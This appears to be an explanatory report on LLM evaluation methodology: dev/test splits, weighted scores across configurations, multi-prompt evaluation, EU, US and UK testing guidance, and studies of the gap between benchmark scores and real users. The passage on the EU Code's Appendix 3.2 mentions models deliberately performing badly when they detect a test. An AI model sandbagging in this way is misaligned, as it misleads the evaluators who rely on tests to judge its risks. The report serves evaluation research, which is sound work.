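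The remedy is to tune the setup on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure performance on another, the test set. Evaluators can study failures on the development set and change the setup as often as they like, then run the final version on the test set. A prompt that merely contains hints for the development tasks will not help on the test set. Google did something similar for Gemini Ultra when it chose the agreement threshold using separate questions.

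METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two. It suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version of the agent, which might do better on the test set. Separating the two sets works only if evaluators don't keep returning to the test set for ideas, which would turn it into a second development set.

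Even with a clean split, a scaffold can become tailored to particular public projects if both sets contain bugs from them. Its test score would then be a fair estimate for similar bugs but might be too high for a company's private code. To check, the evaluator needs tasks from other projects.

### Unequal effort and rare ceilings

Comparisons between models are harder to defend if some models get more tuning than others, which can happen without any commercial motive. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and less time on the others. Companies also differ in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of eight developers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described some of their elicitation methods for safety tests, while the other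 five had not mentioned any.

Evaluators can reduce the bias by giving every model the same tuning budget, measured in hours and compute, and letting the setups differ. This won't be perfectly fair, because a team may know one model better than another. For a safety decision, though, the ranking may not matter. A government that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs the best estimate of that model's ability, even if another model was tuned less.

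Few people reach a model's best performance, and the remaining objection is that this makes it a poor guide to ordinary use. Supporters can reply that not every user has to do the tuning, because one company can build an expensive setup and sell it to millions of people. A method that only specialists use today may also become a default later.

That reply depends on someone building the product. Until then, a buyer who relies on the highest score may pay for performance they never get. A government looking for dangerous abilities risks more by underestimating a model, but a hospital choosing one to summarise patient records risks more by overestimating it. An overestimate could harm patients, while an underestimate might only mean the hospital misses a useful tool.

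## The case for matching the test to the use

A hospital and a government can need different scores for the same model because they are asking about different uses of it. On the third view, neither a default nor an engineered configuration is right in itself. An evaluator should first decide whose use a claim is about, then test the configurations those people have and give the common ones more weight.

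Matching the test to the use sometimes takes only one configuration. A hospital that has already built its software, for example, can test the model only inside that software. Matching is harder for anyone who evaluates models for many users, such as the maintainer of a public leaderboard, because those users set up their models differently.

### A weighted score

One formula covers both cases:

V(m) = Σ_c w(c) × s(m, c)

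Here s(m, c) is the score of model m in configuration c, and w(c) is the share of use that happens in that configuration, with the shares adding up to 1. Testing only the default gives it a weight of 1 and every other configuration a weight of 0. Testing a model at its best replaces the weighted sum with a maximum, so only the highest score counts, even if hardly anyone uses that configuration.

Suppose model A scores 60 in its default configuration and 70 in an engineered one, while model B scores 55 and 78. If a share p of use is engineered, then

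V(A) = 60(1 − p) + 70p = 60 + 10p

V(B) = 55(1 − p) + 78p = 55 + 23p

B is the better choice when 55 + 23p is greater than 60 + 10p, that is, when p is above 5/13 (about 38%).

| Share of use that is engineered | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 20% | 62.0 | 59.6 |
| 38.5% (5/13) | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| 100% | 70.0 | 78.0 |

Evaluators would recommend A to everyone if they tested the models in their default configurations, and B if they tested each model at its best. Either recommendation would be wrong for some readers.

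How to measure a "share of use" depends on the claim. A firm that sends a million requests a day through its own scaffold is one customer but may account for more use than thousands of people with a phone app. A consumer organisation would probably count people, while an economist estimating how much work a model does would count tasks.

An average is the wrong summary for some claims. If attackers with a strong setup make up 1% of users, their configuration gets a weight of 0.01 and barely affects V, although a single success could do enormous harm. A government worried about those attackers needs the maximum score over only the configurations plausibly within their skill and budget.

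### Testing many phrasings

Researchers have applied this idea most thoroughly to prompts. In multi-prompt evaluation, the evaluator runs a test with many phrasings of the same instruction and summarises the scores. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for this method in *State of What Art?*, using 20 models, all now obsolete, and 39 tasks. For two of their three benchmarks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new versions of each task's instructions and removed the faulty ones by hand, leaving about 240 phrasings per task on one benchmark and 175 on the other.

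They argued that the right summary depends on who will read it. They recommended the average over all phrasings, which is the weighted score with equal weights, for developers presenting a new model. They recommended the maximum for a firm building a particular application, since such a firm usually places the user's input inside a fixed instruction, so it can look for the best wording and keep it.

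They also proposed a combined score for products such as general chatbots, which have to perform well but also cope with varied prompts:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On a task about rhyming words, the small model Falcon-Instruct-7B reached 0.74 with its best phrasing but averaged only 0.17 across all phrasings. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. That number isn't a success rate anyone would observe, so a reader still needs the two figures behind it.

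Later researchers added the worst score and the score that a given percentage of phrasings exceed. The main summaries suit different readers.

| Summary over phrasings | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Mean | Someone whose users will word their requests in many ways |
| Spread | Someone deciding how far to trust a score from a single phrasing, or whether a prompt is worth tuning |
| Worst case | Someone who can't control the wording and for whom failures are expensive |
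| Best case | A firm that will write its own fixed prompt, or a government assessing misuse |

NAAIMES suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. "Worst case" can be confusing because it means the lowest score for a medical chatbot but, from society's point of view, the highest score for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

A score for a whole test can also hide differences between questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, therefore start from the individual question. They call the share of equivalent phrasings that a model answers correctly the question's "accessibility", A. From this they calculate the chance that at least one of k phrasings succeeds and the chance that all k do, averaged over the questions:

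Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Two models with the same mean score of 60% could suit different uses. Suppose model X answers 60% of questions correctly in every phrasing and the rest in none, while model Y answers every question correctly in 60% of phrasings. With five phrasings, X scores 60% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while Y scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5. Y would suit a programmer who can try again and can check each answer by running the code. X would suit an automated service that has to work however a customer words the request.

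Faghih and colleagues tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks and found 118 pairs with means within two points of each other. In 53% of those pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. That figure is less striking than it sounds. With two phrasings, the two measures always add up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, a lead on one measure is an equal deficit on the other. Reversals are not automatic with five phrasings, but many were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same mean, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

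The measures can also reveal changes that an average mostly hides. When Faghih and colleagues turned on thinking in Qwen3 models, MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points on average, but the share of questions the models answered correctly in every phrasing fell by 10.9 points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly recommends reporting separate figures for the share of questions a model answers correctly in every phrasing, on average across phrasings, and in at least one phrasing.

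Testing several phrasings provides information that repeating a single phrasing doesn't. In a smaller experiment with four models, Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

However, multi-prompt evaluation covers only part of a configuration. Faghih and colleagues kept the system prompt, tools and sampling settings fixed, so their results show the effect of users rephrasing a question, but not of switching to a different product.

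### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the matching principle to safety tests. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later. The testing provisions are in the Code's safety and security chapter, which the institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply only to the most advanced models, and the chapter's lead drafters expected them to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

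The Code defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), affordances (such as access to tools and computing power) or effects. The purpose is to measure accurately the full range of these that "can likely be attained".

Under the Code, external validity means that evaluators have calibrated a test well enough to use its results as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer can support this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. The test therefore doesn't have to match the real world perfectly, but the developer should know where it doesn't. The Code also requires reproducibility and internal validity, which concerns the accuracy of results within the test itself.

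Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberately performing badly when it detects a test. The techniques it mentions include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changing the scaffold, the tools and the amount of computing available while the model answers.

The appendix then sets two minimum standards. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools. Expected use includes products the developer is planning or considering, as well as existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

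The first standard takes the maximum over the configurations that misusers could build, and the second requires the test to include the setups of real products. Neither takes an average. If the developer of model B planned to offer only a plain chat app, a test of expected use alone would give 55. But if attackers could build the engineered configuration, the developer would also have to test that, and would find 78. The second standard can also be more demanding than the first, since a company's own product may have a better scaffold than any attacker could make.

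The Code leaves developers to judge how skilled the relevant misusers are, which gives them a reason to assume weak ones. Its security provisions describe one kind of outside attacker in detail, a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 3.2 has no such reference point for elicitation. The Code does describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it requires engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores. A determined group with several months could still get further than an evaluation team with four weeks.

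### Guidance from the US, the UK and their partners

American guidance is voluntary but follows similar principles. NIST's January 2026 draft lists comparability, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation, as principles for designing a test. These include aims from all three views, so an evaluator still has to decide which matters most. Under the draft, that decision depends partly on the stakes, and high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

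Researchers at Princeton quoted that line in their response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and asked NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. They recommended running every task several times and varying the prompts, the data formats and the faults an agent encounters. In their tests of 14 models, agents often handled real technical failures such as service timeouts well, but failed when someone reworded an instruction. They also argued that whether a score is good enough depends on the use. An agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work, but not when it acts alone.

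The NAAIMES guidance, whose backers include the EU, the UK and the US, is the most explicit about how far to standardise. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented it in July as the network's first best practice document. NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to decide whether every model should get the same prompt and settings based on the purpose of the test. Someone testing a customer-facing application should approximate its real prompts, style of interaction and difficulty. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and justify the choice. They would normally leave safeguards on to measure what customers will experience, but might turn them off to estimate a dangerous ability.

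Two other NIST projects are even closer to actual use. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes a four-stage method that helps organisations design tests around the risks and objectives of their own AI systems. In November 2026, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, compared with using, say, an internet search. When participants write their own prompts, the evaluator doesn't have to guess which phrasings people would choose, but the participants still have to resemble the people the claim is about.

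### Paying for many configurations

The number of configurations grows quickly. Four phrasings, three effort levels, three scaffolds and two hosting services make 72 combinations. Running all of them on a benchmark with 500 tasks would take 36,000 attempts per model, before any repeats.

An evaluator who wants only the weighted average can avoid most of this work. For each task, the software can draw one configuration at random, with probability equal to its weight. The average over 500 tasks is then an unbiased estimate of V and takes only 500 attempts. Mizrahi and colleagues used a version of this method for OpenAI's models, which were expensive to run. They picked a random phrasing for every example in a task and repeated this 20 times.

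Random draws reveal little about rare configurations, or about the best and worst ones. To find the best phrasing, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every phrasing on 10 examples, kept the top 100 for another 10, and ran only the top 10 on the rest. With 175 phrasings and 100 examples, this search takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. A good phrasing can drop out early through bad luck, so the search may miss the best one. Mizrahi and colleagues also found that evaluators may not need to check machine-written phrasings by hand, because removing the faulty ones (about 10% on one benchmark and 16% on the other) hardly changed the rankings.

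Sampling doesn't reduce the work of building an engineered configuration. A scaffold takes just as long to develop whether the evaluator runs it on 50 tasks or 500. Evaluators can reserve this work for important decisions. The EU Code, for instance, allows lighter tests at intermediate points in a model's life, which don't have to meet Appendix 3, and requires the full procedure before release. NAAIMES leaves open whether less resource-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice.

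### Unknown and changing weights

Evaluators rarely know how much weight to give each phrasing. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often people use each one, so they count all of them equally. They also had a language model write the phrasings, and it may not word questions the way the public does.

A rough estimate is often enough, though. In the example with models A and B, a buyer only needs to know whether the engineered share is above or below 38%. Someone who believes it is between 50% and 80% can choose B without a more precise estimate. If one model is better in every configuration that matters, the weights don't affect the choice. A mistake near the break-even point also loses little. For example, at an engineered share of 30%, choosing B instead of A loses 1.1 points.

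Default testing has the same problem, since it treats the engineered share as zero. That may be nearly true for a phone app, but it is a poor guess for a coding model that most customers run in their own scaffolds.

Adjustable weights create a new way to make a model look better than it is. The company that sells B could assume 60% of use is engineered and publish a winning score of 68.8 against 66.0. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the weights before seeing any results and publishing each configuration's score separately. Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own. Separate scores also help because the average may not match any user's experience. For example, B's average is 66.5 if half its users get 55 and the other half get 78.

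The shares of default and engineered use will also change over time. If engineered use rises from 30% to 50%, the better choice switches from A to B, although neither model has changed. An evaluator who kept separate scores for each configuration can quickly recalculate the result, and needs new tests only when people adopt a configuration that nobody has measured.

Weights that depend on the task are harder to handle. People who build elaborate setups may do so because their work is difficult, while people who keep the defaults may ask easier questions. A benchmark that gives both configurations the same tasks would then misjudge what each group experiences, even if the shares were accurate. To correct for this, the evaluator would need to know which tasks people use each configuration for. The companies that run the apps and APIs are in the best position to find out, but they have a conflict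 of interest because they also sell models.

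## How people actually configure the models they use

Published company data gives a partial picture of how many users keep the default settings, and researchers have watched members of the public use chatbots in controlled trials.

### What ChatGPT users get

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to pick it from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI automated most of that choice with a router, which sends each question either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chooses based on how complex the conversation is, whether it needs tools, and whether the user has asked for more thought, for example by typing "think hard about this".

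Three days after GPT-5 launched, Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. It had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Willison took this as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. The rise probably came from OpenAI changing the default, since people's interest in reasoning can hardly have changed that much in three days.

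Even after GPT-5's release, only 7% of free users and 24% of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day. The figure for free users may be an early reading, because OpenAI had said that full reasoning might take a few days to reach them. Still, few free users were getting the high reasoning effort that OpenAI used for the benchmarks in its GPT-5 announcement and called "the upper bound of what a user might experience" in ChatGPT.

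A year later, users regained some of the choice. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna became the default model on the Free and Go plans in August 2026. Free users also got an optional "Think" button that gives the model more time on hard questions. Plus and Pro subscribers got more control over effort through a slider for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If people treat the button as they treated the old menu, most will seldom press it, though one button is easier to use than a list of model names.

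These defaults are hard to match to a published score. OpenAI tuned this version of Sol for everyday conversation and offers it only in ChatGPT's chat mode, while Codex, its coding agent, runs a different version under the same name. The date of a score also matters, because newer default models can make far fewer errors. In an internal OpenAI test with financial, medical and legal prompts, Luna gave 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave 68% fewer. If the older model made errors in 10% of its answers, Luna would make them in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. On that test, the free and paid models were much closer to each other than to the older one.

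### The Oxford trial

Users also write the prompt and must interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK that measured how much this matters for medical advice.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday complaints, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario they agreed on the right next step, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

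The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a next step and named the conditions they considered relevant. Naming one correct condition was enough for an answer to count. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions with no person involved.

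| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

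### Where the conversations failed

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when a model had the full scenario. That drop of about 26 percentage points came from what people told the models or how the models responded. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

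Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, though the missing detail could explain at least part of the difference.

People also had trouble using the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

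The participants weren't ill, which limits how far the result applies to real patients. Someone in pain can describe it without consulting a page of text, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The trial also used APIs and its own chat window to access the models, so it didn't test finished apps such as ChatGPT.

### Why simulated users missed the problem

Recruiting people is slow, so evaluators often have a second model play the user. The Oxford researchers also gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

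The simulated scores were too high, and evaluators could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount, because the simulation also failed to identify which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing the next step, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores.

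The simulated patients behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten attempts ended in the right next step or all ten ended in a wrong one. Some real patients leave out the main symptom, ask only whether it could be stress, or ignore good advice. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users were predictable, cooperative and well organised.

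*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on tau-bench, where an agent helps a customer. The simulators cooperated too readily and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models did not consistently simulate users more realistically.

### Newer models and better questions

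The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested were all obsolete by 2026. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with current models and members of the public. The closest match is a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. A copy of its registration on Syfrah describes a comparison between people using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and people using a search engine.

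Some evidence on newer models comes from tests without real users. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveal danger signs later. They tried each case on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations without a system prompt, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. For the sore leg, all three suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything that might reveal a blood clot.

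A short system prompt that told the models to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none, but the models didn't always ask the right questions. One vomiting patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. Even with the prompt, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Each combination ran only once with a scripted patient, so the counts show that the problem still occurs in newer models but not how common it is.

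Developers can go further and build the whole assistant around asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found, in a study of 130 people, that participants preferred an assistant designed to seek missing context over the model it was built on. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues had a purpose-built system interview 100 patients before their appointments. In 90% of cases, the system's list of possible diagnoses included the patient's eventual diagnosis.

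That 90% measures what the system listed, not what the patients concluded, so it isn't comparable with the Oxford trial's 34.5%. The patients discussed the list with a doctor, who could sort the good suggestions from the bad. The study had no control group, but it suggests that a system that asks for missing facts can get much of the information it needs from real patients.

### A clean prompt is an engineered input

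The Oxford researchers reached 94.9% without tuning the models. They used plain prompts with no worked examples, which most evaluators would call a default test. But they had engineered the input, which was a complete case that doctors had revised until the right next step was unambiguous, followed by a direct question.

Benchmarks usually test models without users. Bean and colleagues scored three models on medical exam questions about the same conditions that people tried to name using the models. In all 30 pairings of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the score of the people using it. In several pairings, the model scored above 80% and the people scored below 20%.

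The problem also occurs outside medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into 7,336 conversations between people and two models, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B. On subjects including mathematics and physics, a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. An evaluation with every setting at its default can therefore still fail to represent people who use the defaults. A weighted score over configurations has to cover the messages people write as well as the settings they choose.

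Artificial prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's health product sorted cases into four levels of urgency and rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the prompt resembled an exam because it required a letter from A to D and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first.

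The researchers tested five newer models on 17 of their own cases. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam instructions and 70.1% with messages written like a patient's. The difference was much larger for one asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care every time when allowed to answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

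The researchers couldn't use ChatGPT Health in their region, so these results don't show that it performs well. When they removed the exam instructions from the original study's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Each simulated patient was a single message written by a language model, so the 70.1% isn't an estimate of what real patients would get.

### Systems that companies and programmers build

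In a system that a company has built, the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives. A shop's chatbot, for example, might have a system prompt that sets out the returns policy. When a customer writes one sentence about a late parcel, retrieval software adds relevant passages from the shop's documents to the prompt, and a tool lets the model look up the order, so the model may receive several pages of text.

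Many office workers use setups like this without designing them. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*, ChatGPT Business has seven million seats. Some employees work in Projects, which keep chats together and can give them shared context, and others use GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The most common GPTs turn company knowledge into a reusable assistant or connect to internal systems.

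Programmers often work through scaffolds such as Codex or Claude Code, where the model can read files, change them and run tests. If a programmer forgets to mention which version of a library a project uses, the agent can look it up, which gives it a way around the problem in the Oxford trial. A medical chatbot can't examine the patient, and searching the internet won't reveal a symptom the patient has left out. Command R+ could search, yet its users did no better than the others.

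### Counting people and counting work

Plain chat has by far the most users. OpenAI reported a billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web put the number of Codex users at five million, about 20% of whom weren't developers. That is one Codex user for every 200 ChatGPT users, even after the number of Codex users had grown fivefold in six months.

According to SmarterX, the share of individual Codex users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time in a given week. At OpenAI itself, Codex accounted for more than 99% of employees' work output, but OpenAI doesn't cap their usage, and few other workplaces would have a similar share.

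In the earlier example of models A and B, B became the better choice once engineered setups made up about 38% of use. If ChatGPT and Codex were the whole market, Codex would reach that share only if its average user were weighted the same as 125 average ChatGPT users. That would not happen if an evaluator counted people, but it might if they counted hours of skilled work, because a single Codex task can replace a day's labour while many chats settle a quick question.

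The public data can't narrow this down much further. OpenAI's regular ChatGPT statistics cover only individual plans, and OpenAI acknowledges that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex probably underrepresents business and technical use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Work may have moved to company accounts and agents, or personal use may have grown faster. None of these figures covers API traffic from firms' own products or the use of other companies' agents.

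The available figures suggest that people use different setups for different tasks. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. Office workers mainly use Codex to produce things such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users*.

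People can use an engineered system without engineering it themselves. SmarterX reports that about a quarter of Codex users have saved "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex work. Some of the others may customise Codex in different ways, but many probably use the scaffold as OpenAI supplies it. For them the product default is an engineered configuration, and testing the bare model through an API would leave out most of what they use.

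## How far prompts change scores and rankings

The prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change, and early experiments suggested that scores depended heavily on its trivial details. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the prompt formatting for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed the capitalization of a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields, or the style of the option markers. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats.

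The typical gap was much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten random formats per task. Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 320 formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Even gaps of a few points can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

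Those models are long obsolete. Tests of newer ones show that prompts still change scores and rankings, but mostly for certain kinds of models and tasks. They also show that some of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers.

### HELM's prompt against four alternatives

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) re-tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven HELM benchmarks, three general and four medical. They compared a common HELM setup, which gives no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning, with four alternatives. The simplest put HELM's instruction into a more structured template, and the next added a request to reason step by step. The other two used automatic optimisers, programs that search for high-scoring prompts.

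One of these, Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS), leaves the instruction alone and looks for good worked examples:

1. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the answers that score well enough as candidate examples.
2. It draws a random set of up to three examples and adds them to the prompt.
3. It scores that prompt on separate validation questions.
4. After 16 trials with different sets, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

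The other, MIPROv2, collects examples in the same way but also rewrites the instruction. It prompts a language model to propose new instructions from a summary of the data, some examples and the results of earlier trials. Testing every combination of instruction and examples would take too much computation, so MIPROv2 uses earlier results to estimate which combinations are likely to do well and tests those next. It ran 13 trials. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions.

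| Prompt | Average score | Extra prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 60.5% | – |
| Structured template | 61.4% | 138 |
| Template with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| BFRS | 66.5% | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2% | 1,816 |

Scores rose by an average of 6 points when each model was given its best alternative prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced nearly all of that gain. The optimisers added almost nothing more, although their prompts were about ten times as long.

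The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. o3 Mini was the only reasoning model of the six, so it worked through each problem even without an instruction to do so. HELM used the same prompt for every model and included no instruction to reason, which gave o3 Mini an advantage.

When each model got its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the reversals, with 95% confidence intervals.

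| Benchmark | Model | HELM's prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult questions in many subjects) | o3 Mini | 77.1% ± 3.1 | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% ± 2.7 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% ± 2.3 | 84.2% ± 2.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% ± 2.4 | 90.7% ± 1.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes) | o3 Mini | 34.0% ± 2.9 | 34.7% ± 3.0 |
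| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% ± 2.5 | 35.3% ± 3.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, the two models' intervals overlap under both prompts, so neither ranking is secure. GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is much clearer. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini appeared to be 13 points better than Claude under HELM's prompt, but the two were practically tied under the best prompts, once Claude was asked to reason. HELM's result could therefore have misled someone choosing a model for medical calculations.

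Each score came from a single run at temperature zero. The intervals account for chance variation in which questions were in the test, but not in the optimiser's search. Picking the best of four alternatives by their test scores also tends to overstate the gain, though probably not by much here, since the step-by-step prompt alone gained 5.7 points.

Optimisers can also make a prompt worse. MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. That benchmark had 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, few enough for a poor prompt to be selected by chance.

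### A separate prompt for each model

Companies that build products usually tune the prompt for the model they use. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects model rankings. Most of them work at the software company SAP, and five of their eight datasets came from business uses such as extracting data from delivery notes and turning requests into database queries. They gave five anonymised models from 2024 the same starting prompt, then optimised it separately for each. GPT-4o criticised the instructions and suggested changes, and the software kept a change only if it raised the score on validation questions.

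They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, and −1 means it reversed completely. The average tau was 0.23 when the optimiser changed only the instructions. Ignoring ties, that means about 62% of pairs kept their order. On the three public datasets, optimising the worked examples as well gave an average of 0.36.

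The effect depended heavily on the task. Tau was 0.95 for sorting users' requests into three categories, which the models already did well, and −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant. On GSM8K, the top model changed from a closed commercial model to an open one with 8 billion parameters.

These averages probably overstate how often a buyer would choose differently. Tau gives a swap between two nearly equal models the same weight as a swap between two that are far apart, and Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the optimisation to measure how much the rankings would change by chance. They also left out reasoning models.

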